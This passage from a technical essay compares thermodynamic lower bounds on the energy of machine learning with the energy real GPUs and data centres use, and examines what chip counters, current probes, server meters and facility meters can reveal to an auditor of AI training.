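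*Dissipative Learning* tries to turn the analogy into a claim about physical energy. It proposes that regularisation (any technique that discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely) is forgetting, that forgetting is erasure, and that regularisation must therefore use energy. The argument is weak for stored numbers. Weight decay, one of the paper's examples, multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. Apart from rounding, dividing by the same factor restores the old weight, so the shrinking erases no information.

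### The minimum for fitting a line

A literal calculation for stored numbers does exist, for about the simplest learning task there is. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, consider n pairs of numbers (x, y), where y = wx plus random noise, and a machine that estimates the slope w from them. The best-fitting slope is

ŵ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ².

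To say what this costs, one has to decide where the computation begins and ends. D'Ambrosia and colleagues follow a convention from *The Stochastic Thermodynamics of Computation*. The machine starts with all its registers in a known state and copies in the data, which in principle takes no energy because the registers are blank. It computes the slope and returns the data registers and any scratch registers to their starting state. Finally it hands the slope on to another system, again at no cost in principle. The only step with an unavoidable cost is the one in the middle, which begins with the data in memory and ends with the slope alone:

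Q ≥ k_B T ln 2 × [H(inputs) − H(output)]

Since the data fully determine the slope, the bracket equals the uncertainty that someone who knows only the slope still has about the data. It therefore measures the information the machine has discarded, and any information the machine keeps lowers the minimum.

The convention also assumes that the machine clears its copy of the data without using the original. If the original is still on a disk, a reversible machine could use it to undo the copying and release no heat.

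For exact regression the inputs are n independent pairs, so H(inputs) is n times the entropy of one pair. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a string of significant digits. D'Ambrosia and colleagues show that a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero has an entropy of about p + 2.46 bits, where p is the number of significant binary digits, almost regardless of how wide the curve is. In bfloat16, p is 8, so a number carries about 10.5 bits in its 16 cells. The rest is mostly exponent cells whose contents are easy to guess. Two such numbers would carry 20.9 bits, but x helps to predict y, which lowers the total by

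½ log₂(1 + SNR),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of wx divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of 3 the reduction is exactly one bit, which leaves about 20 bits per pair.

What the machine learns about the slope grows much more slowly. With a broad bell-curve prior for w, one for which the average signal-to-noise ratio is 3, the data provide about ½ log₂(1 + 3n) bits about the slope. Keeping the slope itself in a more precise format than the data, so that rounding does not spoil it, gives these figures:

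| Data pairs | Bits discarded, about | Minimum heat at 300 kelvin | Bits learned about the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 5.8 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 6.3 |
| 4,000 | 80,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 10.8 |

Doubling the data doubles the minimum heat but adds only half a bit of knowledge, because the variance of the estimate shrinks as 1/(n − 2) and its typical error shrinks only as the square root of that. The extra data also hardly improves the predictions. By the formula that D'Ambrosia and colleagues give for the error on new data, a thousand pairs bring that error within 0.1% of the minimum set by the noise, and two thousand bring it within 0.05%.

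With cleaner data, the machine can also learn more while releasing less heat. If the noise is half as large, the machine learns one more bit about the slope from the same thousand pairs. Each pair also becomes 0.85 bits more predictable, so the minimum falls by about 850 bits in total.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than from a single formula, and D'Ambrosia and colleagues treat that case too. At each step k the machine loads the current weight W_k and a batch of B fresh pairs, computes the next weight W_{k+1} and clears everything else. The minimum for one step is

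Q_k ≥ k_B T ln 2 × [H(W_k) + B·H(x, y) − H(W_{k+1})].

Each weight is the output of one step and an input to the next, so its entropy enters the sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. After τ steps from a known starting weight, only the last weight is left:

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2 × [τB·H(x, y) − H(W_τ)]

Nearly all of the minimum comes from discarding the batches. Overwriting the weights adds nothing to this total, although it seemed to be the step that connects erasure to learning.

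The total also keeps growing after the learning has stopped. D'Ambrosia and colleagues simulate a case with batches of ten, a learning rate of 0.01 and unit variances. By their formulas, the slope settles within about a thousand steps into random fluctuations of about 0.02 around the true value. Each further step still discards ten pairs. They describe these fluctuations with an "effective temperature", which is proportional to the learning rate and is not the physical temperature of the chip.

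The minimum energy needed to make a prediction with the fitted line is near zero, because anyone who knows the slope can recover x from ŵx, apart from rounding. An auditor would hope for this contrast between training and inference, but it depends on the model having a single weight. A network that reduces a photograph to the word "cat" discards nearly everything in the photograph, and D'Ambrosia and colleagues expect inference in larger models to have a minimum above zero.

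### Erasing the data or erasing every step

D'Ambrosia and colleagues call their minimum "all-at-once" because it ignores everything between input and output. This makes it very small for a large language model. For example, a model might have 671 billion weights and be trained on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models read. With a vocabulary of about 130,000, a token carries at most 17 bits, so discarding the whole training text would release at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ joules in the ideal case. Storing 10.5 bits in each weight would lower this figure by less than 3%.

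*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, the paper on the elastic network, uses a different benchmark for digital machines, counting 16 erased bits for every arithmetic operation. For a model of this kind, that is about 10⁻⁸ joules per token, or roughly 150,000 joules for the run. This is about two hundred billion times the figure for the ideal all-at-once machine, although both are Landauer minimums for the same training run. They differ because an ordinary chip overwrites the intermediate results that the ideal machine unwinds. The larger figure is more realistic for existing hardware, and it is the number of operations multiplied by a constant.

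The layout of a circuit also affects how much entropy it produces, even when the inputs and the answer are the same. Condon and colleagues compare two circuits that check whether n random bits are all 1. A tree-shaped circuit, which combines the bits in pairs and then combines the results, is fast, but its entropy production grows in proportion to n. A chain that takes in one bit at a time is slow, but its entropy production stays below a fixed limit however long the chain is.

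### Reversible computing

A computer can avoid erasing intermediate results if it takes only steps it can undo. Vitányi traces the idea to a little-noticed 1963 paper by Yves Lecerf and to Bennett in 1973. In Bennett's method, the machine records every step on a separate history tape. Once it has the answer, it copies it into blank memory and runs the computation backwards, which clears the history tape without erasing anything. The machine ends with the original input x and the answer f(x), and in principle the process can release as little heat as one likes.

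Making a computation reversible increases the memory it needs. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* reports that, for a computation of T steps that needs S cells, the reversible version takes only a constant factor longer, but its memory grows with S + T because the history tape needs room for every step. Bennett's second method, from 1989, saves memory by keeping only occasional checkpoints and recomputing what lies between them. A run of about a million segments then needs about 20 checkpoints, but the machine has to compute some segments thousands of times, and the whole run takes about 3,300 times as long. Vitányi also describes compromises, such as finishing the same run with three fewer checkpoints by erasing 31 checkpoints' worth of bits.

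The method can be tuned to use less time or less memory, but nobody has found a general way to keep both close to what the ordinary program uses. Vitányi called this the main open problem in 2005, and Condon and colleagues still list it as open.

A reversible computer is also slow if nothing drives it forwards. It moves forwards and backwards through its program at random, so it needs on the order of n² steps to finish a program of n steps, or about a trillion steps for a program of a million. Bennett proposed using a little energy on each step, much less than k_B T ln 2, to keep the machine moving in the right direction.

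Leftover inputs also accumulate, because a machine that runs one computation after another has to store every old x. Vitányi notes that a reversible computer with finite memory must eventually erase something. After training, a reversible machine would hold both the weights and the data. It could put off the main item in the linear regression calculation for as long as it had storage, or avoid it entirely by cancelling its copy of the data against a permanent archive. Learning is not inherently irreversible, since reversible algorithms for linear regression and gradient descent already exist, as D'Ambrosia and colleagues point out.

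Reversible logic does not guarantee low heat. A wire copies its input to its output, which is a reversible operation, yet wires produce a sizable share of the heat in real computers, according to *The Stochastic Thermodynamics of Computation*. Logically irreversible operations can also produce little heat. Condon and colleagues describe a particle in a cylinder that stands for 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when it is in the bottom half. Slowly pushing the particle into the bottom half with a piston erases the bit. Letting the piston slowly back out returns all the work but does not restore the bit. They judge that reversible hardware is not ready for widespread use.

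### A network made of springs

The elastic network avoids erasure differently. In an ordinary neural network, each layer computes its values from the layer before. In the physical version, a spring-like force pulls each layer towards the values this computation would give, and the total energy is zero when every layer has them. To run the network, one fixes the input and lets the rest settle.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that it could give back as work. The paper's central result is that a settled network has the same free energy for every input and every set of weights. Slowly changing the input from one picture to the next therefore takes no net work. This is because the network has only one resting state for each input. Landauer's bound applies to memories with several long-lived states, such as the cells of a chip, and the spring network never creates such a memory while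 it runs.

Inference at a finite speed takes work, and the minimum is inversely proportional to the time allowed. At the fastest usable speed, the minimum is about k_B T for each unit in the widest layer, however many weights connect the layers. In simulations of a small network that reads handwritten digits, the work came within 4% of the theoretical minimum when the inputs changed slowly. When the inputs changed too fast for the network to finish its computation, the work fell again and accuracy fell to chance.

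No one should expect a real device to reach these values. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a thermodynamic computer would need about 10⁵ k_B T to classify one handwritten digit, and that a digital chip running an equivalent network would need 5 × 10¹² k_B T.

To train the spring network, one fixes both the input and the correct output. The two usually conflict, which strains the springs. The strain energy is the loss, and the weights gradually shift to reduce it. One part of the resulting heat comes from moving the network from example to example. It grows with the number of examples but vanishes if the changes are slow enough. A second part remains at any speed because thermal motion constantly jostles the weights. The loss must fall by at least about k_B T per weight for what the network has learned to stand out from this jostling, and the total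 heat from training is then a few k_B T per weight. For 671 billion weights, k_B T per weight is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules in total.

This second part comes closer than anything in digital hardware to what an auditor would like to measure:

heat = (1 + R) × fall in average loss

The factor R is large when different examples pull the weights in different directions. In the simulated training runs, the heat was close to proportional to the right-hand side, though about three times as large. But an auditor would have to know R, which depends on the data and changes during training. A meter would also measure the heat from moving between examples, which in the simulation was about twice as large. A falling loss on the training data can reflect memorisation as well as learning.

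The minimum thus depends heavily on the kind of machine:

| | Chip that erases after every operation | Ideal digital machine that erases only its data | Spring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum heat for inference | Proportional to the number of operations | Near zero if the output reveals the input | Zero if slow; about k_B T per unit of the widest layer at full speed |
| Minimum heat for training | Proportional to the number of operations, on every example | Entropy of the data minus entropy of the weights, times k_B T ln 2 | A few k_B T per weight, plus a part that vanishes if slow |

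The figures for the spring network leave out some things that a working machine would need. Nothing in the idealised network holds the weights in place once training ends, so a real one would need some kind of latch, which would itself use energy for writing, holding and resetting. The theory also does not yet cover attention. An operator could not copy a trained spring network the way one copies a digital model, so a second network would need its own training.

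## How far real processors are from the minimum

Commercial processors release vastly more heat than any of these idealised machines, and almost none of it comes from the physics of erasing information.

### Where a processor's energy goes

Nearly all processors use a type of circuit called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). To represent a 1, the circuit charges a short stretch of wire, and the transistors attached to it, up to the supply voltage. To represent a 0, it lets the charge drain away. The energy turns into heat in the process, whether or not anyone still needed the bit. The power that the chip draws is

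P = αCV²f + P_stat

Here C is the total capacitance, the amount of charge the circuits hold per volt, V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of clock cycles per second. The activity factor α is the share of the capacitance that switches each cycle. P_stat is static power, which the chip draws even when nothing switches, for example because current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off.

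A chip that completes N operations in each cycle completes Nf per second, so the energy per operation is

P / (Nf) = αCV²/N + P_stat/(Nf)

Kimpson and colleagues point out that the clock speed cancels from the switching term. A faster clock still tends to make each operation use more energy, because it needs a higher voltage and the switching term grows with the square of the voltage. The static term is larger per operation when a chip is slow or half-idle, because the same leakage is spread over fewer operations.

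These formulas contain no term for what a model learns. The chip's power management sets the voltage and clock speed, while the hardware and number format largely determine the capacitance per operation. Only the activity factor depends on the data, because a wire uses switching energy only when its value changes. On the A100, the choice of numbers to multiply changes the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two. But random numbers flip many wires and contain nothing to learn, so this difference in energy isn't evidence of learning either.

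Much of the energy goes into moving numbers rather than doing arithmetic on them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical energy use in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, about 200 million times the Landauer bound, even though copying a bit need not erase anything. Fetching a bit from the separate memory chips takes about 5 picojoules. At that rate, fetching one 16-bit weight uses as much energy as a hundred arithmetic operations, so programmers try to use each weight many times once it is on the chip.

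Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, broke down the energy used by one large matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, on NVIDIA's B200, a newer data-centre chip than the A100. Data movement used 17.9% of the energy, even though it overlapped with the arithmetic and so added no time. They cut this share to 12.6%, and the total energy for the same calculation by 5.5%, by dividing the matrices into larger blocks and scheduling them better.

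Energy use can fall even when the number of operations rises. To multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers, NVIDIA's GB200 can use its 32-bit circuits, or it can split each number into three 16-bit pieces and add up nine products. The second method needs nine times as many multiplications, but *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that this method is about 40% more energy-efficient on large matrices and usually slightly more accurate.

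Software also affects how efficiently a processor uses energy. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network, on the B200 and its successor, the B300. The B200 processed 8.8 images per joule and the B300 only 2.9. The B300 drew 36% of its power limit, apparently because it spent much of its time idle between small tasks. Zand and colleagues suspect the cause was either the overhead of launching each task or software not yet tuned for the new chip. On a different network, which consists of a few large matrix multiplications, the B300 was more efficient.

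Leakage depends on how manufacturers build the transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate that 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of modern ones, which have a raised fin, would leak about a hundredth of a watt. A chip also needs power for its memory and other support circuits. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew 63 watts while idle, which would be enough to erase 2 × 10²² bits per second at the Landauer bound.

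Fans, pumps, network switches and power converters outside the chip also use energy. Less than half the power an AI data centre consumes reaches the chips, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

### The gap per operation

Kimpson and colleagues timed matrix multiplications on the A100 and divided the energy by the number of operations, which gave 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules per operation in 16-bit arithmetic. Each extra operation on a chip that was already switched on used less energy, about 0.77 picojoules in 16 bits and 0.53 in 8 bits. For newer chips, dividing the power limit by the advertised peak rate gives a best case. The B200's limit is 1,000 watts, and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists its peak as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16 bits and twice that in 8 bits. Real workloads use somewhat more energy per operation, because large matrix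 multiplications push the chip to its power limit and it then lowers its clock speed.

| Chip and number format | Energy per operation | Multiple of the Landauer bound for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit, measured | 1.1 to 2.2 pJ | 380 to 760 million |
| A100, 8-bit, extra work only, measured | 0.53 pJ | 185 million |
| H100, 16-bit, at peak rate | 0.7 pJ | 250 million |
| B200, 16-bit, at peak rate | 0.44 pJ | 155 million |
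| B200, 8-bit, at peak rate | 0.22 pJ | 77 million |

The last column compares a whole operation with the erasure of a single bit, which somewhat overstates the chips' excess over the minimum. A 16-bit multiplication takes in 32 bits and outputs 16, so it can discard about 16 bits if the chip does not keep the inputs. Counted this way, the B200's excess falls to a factor of about ten million in either format. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* reaches the same order of magnitude from the roughly 0.1 joules that current hardware uses per token when training a large model.

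One can also measure the gap per transistor switch. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100, the chip between the A100 and the B200, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, which is typical, each switch uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 17,000 times the Landauer bound. The gap for the same chip could therefore be a factor of 250 million, 15 million or 17,000, depending on what counts as an erased bit. All three figures measure the efficiency of the hardware, not how much a model has learned.

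### A frontier training run

The gap is far larger for a whole training run. A worked example requires the energy used, the number of weights, an estimate of how much information each weight stores, and the amount of training text.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules, to train Grok 4. Epoch multiplies 246 million hours of H100 time by 700 watts, then by 2.03 for other computer hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips rarely draw their maximum power. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because it rests largely on vague public statements by xAI. By this estimate, the chips alone used about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ joules.

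The model in this example has a trillion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens. These are round numbers, not Grok 4's specifications, but the gap between real processors and the minimum is so wide that a tenfold error in either would not change the conclusion.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a weight can store by training hundreds of small language models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to generalise from, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the amount of data grew, the number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Doubling the memory cells for each weight, from 16 bits to 32, raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

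Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, with the lower end coming from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per weight in models that had to memorise random labels. (In this literature, to "grok" is to begin generalising after a period of memorising.) Four bits per weight is therefore a generous assumption, though nobody has made these measurements on a model with a trillion weights.

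| What is erased | Bits | Minimum heat at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| As many bits as the finished model stores | 4 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ J |
| The training text, once, at 16 bits per token | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ J |
| All 16 bits of every weight, a million times over | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.05 J |
| 16 bits for every operation | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10⁷ J |

The third row assumes a million optimiser updates, each erasing every weight completely. The fourth assumes the largest number of 16-bit operations that 246 million H100-hours could produce, about 9 × 10²⁶. The minimum for the fourth row is still only 11 kilowatt-hours, while Epoch AI estimates that the actual run used 310 million kilowatt-hours.

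A meter reading of 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules implies that at most about 4 × 10³⁵ bits were erased, which is 10²³ times what the finished model stores. That limit would be consistent with an operator's claim to have trained one such model, a billion of them, or none. The bound could rule out a chip having stored a trillion-weight model's worth of new information only if the reading were below about 10⁻⁸ joules. An H100 at full power uses that much in 16 trillionths of a second, about a thirtieth of one clock cycle.

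An auditor also could not find the minimum heat for the model's stored information by subtracting every other use of electricity from the meter reading. If the meter is accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is about 3 gigawatt-hours, which is as much electricity as nearly 300 American households use in a year and 10²¹ times that minimum. To detect the minimum this way, the auditor would need a meter accurate to one part in 10²³ and would need to know every other use of electricity in the building just as precisely.

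### Would better hardware help?

The factor of 10²³ is the product of two smaller factors. The run used about 3 × 10⁷ times the minimum energy for a chip that erases 16 bits at every operation, and that minimum is about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ times the minimum for the bits that the finished model stores. More efficient conventional chips can reduce only the first factor. If they eliminated it, a perfect meter would give an exact count of operations, but the energy measured would still be about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ times the minimum for the information in the weights.

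Low-power chips are not especially close to the bound. *Investigating ET-SoC-1 Vector and Parallel Performance with sGEMM* (2026) measured one such chip, the ET-SoC-1, at 147 billion 32-bit operations per joule. That is about seven times as many as the best conventional processor in the comparison, and within 10% of a small NVIDIA GPU running similarly hand-written code. Each operation therefore takes 6.8 picojoules, or 2.4 billion times the Landauer bound for one bit. The B200 uses less energy per operation mainly because it has specialised circuits for shorter numbers.

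Ho and colleagues estimate how much more energy-efficient conventional chips could become. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably against thermal noise. Even a 4-bit multiplication has to switch at least about 30 transistors and charge the wires between them. Combining these requirements, they put the most likely limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of about five. That is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as they report it has for GPUs, chips would reach this limit in about two decades. Each operation would still use more than a million times the Landauer bound for one bit.

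Reversible hardware could in principle reduce the second part as well, because it would not have to erase intermediate results. It would need adiabatic circuits, which move charge slowly and return most of it to the power supply, so less energy is lost as heat. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) lists published designs for reversible adders, multipliers, clocks and whole processors, but designs are not energy measurements. Ho and colleagues leave adiabatic circuits out of their estimate because these circuits are very hard to build in digital CMOS. As with linear regression, even a perfect reversible machine would release heat if it discarded its training data, in this example about sixty times the minimum for the information in the weights.

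Thermodynamic computers, which use thermal noise as part of the calculation, come closer to their own minimum. Researchers have built an eight-cell analogue processor that can invert matrices. For a different, transistor-based design, *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* gives an energy of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per update of a single cell. This is roughly 50,000 times the theoretical minimum for this type of machine, compared with ten million times for ordinary digital chips. The claim that this design could match a GPU on an image task with a ten-thousandth of the energy is a projection.

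Even with the ideal spring network, an auditor could not clearly tell from energy use how much the network had learned. The same paper estimates that, at the scale of a large language model, changing the weights takes about 10⁻²² joules per token of training text, while moving between examples at full speed takes about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, a hundred million times as much.

Some natural machines work near the Landauer bound. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins from genetic instructions, and the energy they use to decode those instructions is within about a factor of ten of the bound, according to research that Wolpert and colleagues cite. Measuring a ribosome's energy use might therefore give a fair idea of how much it had decoded, but a ribosome doesn't learn anything from the instructions it reads.

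## What different power meters actually measure

The figure of 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4 came from chip-hours and rated power, not a meter. A metered figure would depend heavily on where the meter sits. Electricity enters a data centre at the grid connection and passes through transformers, backup batteries and distribution panels to the racks. Power supplies in each server then convert it from alternating to direct current, and regulators next to each chip lower the voltage to about one volt. A meter at any point on this route records all the energy used downstream of it, including what later conversion steps lose as heat.

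| Meter | What it covers | Typical rate of readings | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counter | One processor board with its memory | About 10 new values a second | Operator |
| Current probe on a supply cable | Changes in the current through that cable | 200,000 to 10 million a second | Verifier |
| Server or rack meter | Processors, fans, drives and power supplies | One a second to one every five minutes | Operator or verifier |
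| Facility meter | The whole site, including cooling and other users | About 10 a second in recent proposals | Utility, operator or verifier |

### Counters on the chip

Most NVIDIA processors measure their own power with a shunt resistor, a component with a small, known resistance in the supply line. The voltage across it is proportional to the current, and a monitoring chip converts that voltage into a power reading that software can request. According to NVIDIA documentation cited in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), the reading on the H100 and H200 covers the whole board, including the memory.

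In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) studied more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and compared the power that some of them reported with readings from an external meter. NVIDIA promised accuracy within 5 watts, but the error was roughly ±5% of the power drawn, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700. For any one card, the relationship between reported and actual power was almost perfectly linear, so calibrating the card would remove most of the error. The relationship differed between cards of the same model, so no single correction would work for a whole data centre. Part of the measured error may come from the external meter, whose rated tolerances of 0.1 volts and 0.5 amperes add up to about 5% at 150 watts, though less at higher power.

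Timing can cause much larger errors. The A100 and H100 update their power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers only 25 milliseconds, so the sensor misses three quarters of the running time. The reported power of one short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The gaps matter little for a steady load but a great deal for one that repeats in step with the sensor. When Yang and colleagues switched a test load between high and low power in a 100-millisecond cycle, the error in the measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%.

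They corrected for most of this by running each program repeatedly for several seconds, inserting short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of the cycle, and discarding the start of the recording. Across nine ordinary programs, this cut the average energy error from 39% to 5%. But an auditor can't insert delays into someone else's workload. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external meter, reports that researchers have had to lengthen their test programs by several orders of magnitude to get enough readings from built-in sensors.

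Many data-centre GPUs also have a counter that adds up energy continuously. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on this counter because NVIDIA's power reading is a one-second average, which blurs short bursts of activity. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reads the energy counter on AMD's MI250X and MI300A every few milliseconds and divides each increase in energy by the time elapsed. This recovers power spikes that AMD's own averaging smooths out.

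However, *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found that many workstation and consumer cards lack the counter. Its accuracy is also not well established. Kimpson and colleagues adopted a tolerance of ±5% for the A100's counter, but took the figure from NVIDIA's documentation of power readings on much older chips.

An on-chip GPU power reading can include power used by other components. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU, the general-purpose processor that coordinates the work, in one package. Yang and colleagues ran the two separately and found that the "instant" GPU reading rose when only the CPU was busy, while the "average" reading covered only the GPU.

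A similar error can arise in the analysis. The benchmark software that Zand and colleagues used on the B200 and B300 recorded the power of one GPU but the output of all of them. This made one of its stored efficiency figures too high whenever a test used several GPUs, so Zand and colleagues recalculated it per GPU.

### Current probes

A verifier who doesn't trust these counters can clamp a probe around the cable that supplies the processor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, both did this on an H200 with a Rogowski coil. This is a loop of wire in which a changing current in the cable induces a voltage. It can't detect a steady current, and the probes in both studies respond only to variations faster than about 34 hertz.

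Such a probe cannot measure energy. Suppose the supply voltage V is constant and the current is a steady level I₀ plus fluctuations i(t) that average to zero. The energy used over a time T is then

E = V I₀ T.

The coil records only the fluctuations, which have dropped out. At 12 volts, a card drawing a steady 600 watts would take 50 amperes, but the coil would show nothing, just as it would if the card were switched off. The probe in these studies also does not measure voltage.

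The coil records the pattern of the current in great detail. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time and found that most of the variation from AI workloads lay below 20,000 hertz. Kimpson sampled about 200,000 times a second and recorded 23.4 hours of data. A training step can take a large fraction of a second, which is too slow for the coil to measure directly. But the rapid ripple in the current grows and shrinks as the work changes, so Kimpson tracked the ripple's strength in 2-millisecond frames.

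The lower sampling rate causes aliasing, in which variations too fast for that rate show up as false slower ones. In Kimpson's recordings, this added at most 0.32% to the signal's variance during training. On an idle chip, the false part could be up to 13 times as large as the real one.

To measure joules, a verifier needs the voltage and an instrument that registers steady current. Hall-effect clamps, which sense the magnetic field itself, can go around a cable without interrupting it, but Yang and colleagues describe them as less accurate than shunt resistors. Their external meter used shunts, so the GPU's supply had to run through it. They also needed an adaptor for the circuit-board slot, which can deliver up to 75 watts to a plug-in card, bypassing the supply cable. The setup still missed up to 10 watts from a secondary supply line in the slot.

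### Servers and racks

A server meter captures much that GPU counters leave out. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, compared the two on a server with two of NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GPUs, running a language model that solved programming tasks with the help of software tools. The average power was 1,406 watts:

| Component | Power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 56% |
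| Two CPUs | 333 W | 24% |
| Main memory | 14 W | 1% |
| Fans (estimate) | 133 W | 9% |
| Losses in power supplies and voltage regulators (estimate) | 100 W | 7% |
| Circuit boards, drives and data links (estimate) | 41 W | 3% |

Luo and colleagues found that GPU counters missed 41–45% of the server's energy across all their workloads. An auditor could apply a fixed correction, but only while each component's share of the power stayed the same. When the model was waiting for a tool to finish, the GPUs' power fell from about 800 watts to 150, while the CPUs stayed busy. The researchers measured the total with the server's own sensors and had no external meter to check them against.

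Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, compared the power reported by two older types of GPU card with external measurements of the server's power. The server's power rose almost exactly linearly with the card's reported power, plus a constant amount for the rest of the machine. Correcting the card's reading can therefore give a good estimate of the server's power when the GPU does nearly all the work and the rest of the server runs steadily.

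Idle power is hard to subtract because it depends on what the chip has just been doing. The A100 that idled at 63 watts in Kimpson and colleagues' tests drew 96 watts immediately after heavy work, then fell to about 77 watts over the next few readings. Across ten thousand such chips, the difference between the highest and lowest idle draws would be 333 kilowatts.

### Estimates from rated power

When no readings are available, people often estimate power use from the hardware's rated power, which is roughly the most it is designed to draw. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) checked such estimates against measurements of servers with eight H100s. These servers are rated at 10.2 kilowatts, but even the most demanding training run averaged 7.8. A stress test of all the processors at once reached 8.4 kilowatts, and an idle server drew 1.8.

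Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a formula for a server's average power P during training:

P = P_idle + β log x / (α + log x)

Here x is the number of operations per training step on each server, P_idle is the idle power, and α and β are constants, with separate values of β for language models and image models. Power rises with the amount of work per step, but more and more slowly. The formula's estimates of energy use were off by 11.5% on average. Estimates from the server's rated power were off by 37%, mostly because servers rarely come near that rating. Estimates from the rated power of the GPUs alone were off by 27%, since they leave out the rest of the server. On four further training runs not used to fit the formula, its average error was 5.4%.

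The formula still misses a good deal of the variation in power. It gives the same power per server for two runs that fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter model, because each server performed the same number of operations per step. But the run on 8 servers averaged 7.7 kilowatts per server, while the run on 64 averaged 5.9. The larger run lasted only about two minutes, so its start-up phase may have lowered the average. The formula also requires the auditor to know the workload already.

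Rated power is a particularly poor baseline for catching hidden work. Newkirk and colleagues consider a hypothetical cluster of 2,500 such servers and predict that each would draw 7.3 kilowatts during training. An auditor who expected each server to draw its rated 10.2 kilowatts would overestimate the cluster's draw by 7.25 megawatts, enough to power almost a thousand undeclared servers.

### Whole facilities

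A facility meter's reading includes cooling and other overheads. The standard correction is to divide the reading by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity used by the whole site divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. If a site draws 10 megawatts, its computers use 9.1 megawatts at a PUE of 1.1 and 7.7 at a PUE of 1.3. An auditor who doesn't know which PUE is right could be off by 1.4 megawatts, roughly what 190 of the H100 servers use.

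PUE can change while the computing stays the same, because cooling depends on the weather and the equipment. PUE also depends on where the cooling equipment sits. The twelve fan modules in an H100 server count as computing equipment because they are behind the server's meter. If the operator replaces them with liquid cooling, some of that load moves to pumps elsewhere in the building, so the server meter shows less power for the same work.

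Batteries and generators also make meter readings harder to interpret. A battery between the meter and the computers draws power when it charges, which may be well before the computers use it. The metered energy and the energy the computers use may therefore differ over an hour, though over a long period they match apart from losses in the battery. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) lists backup generators among a data centre's usual equipment, and a meter on the grid connection would miss any electricity they produce. The paper's facility-level figures were modelled rather than metered. The researchers logged the power of H100s every tenth of a second using on-chip sensors and scaled it up with a model of a data centre.

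In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model a facility meter as averaging the power over a short window, multiplying it by a calibration factor and adding noise. Averaging preserves the energy but can erase the pattern, the opposite of what a Rogowski coil does. If power swings up and down once a second and the meter averages over exactly one second, every reading is the same. Their detector for training therefore needs at least two readings a second and a window of no more than half a second. They tested it on simulated power data and mostly assumed that the equipment between the chips and the meter leaves the signal unchanged.

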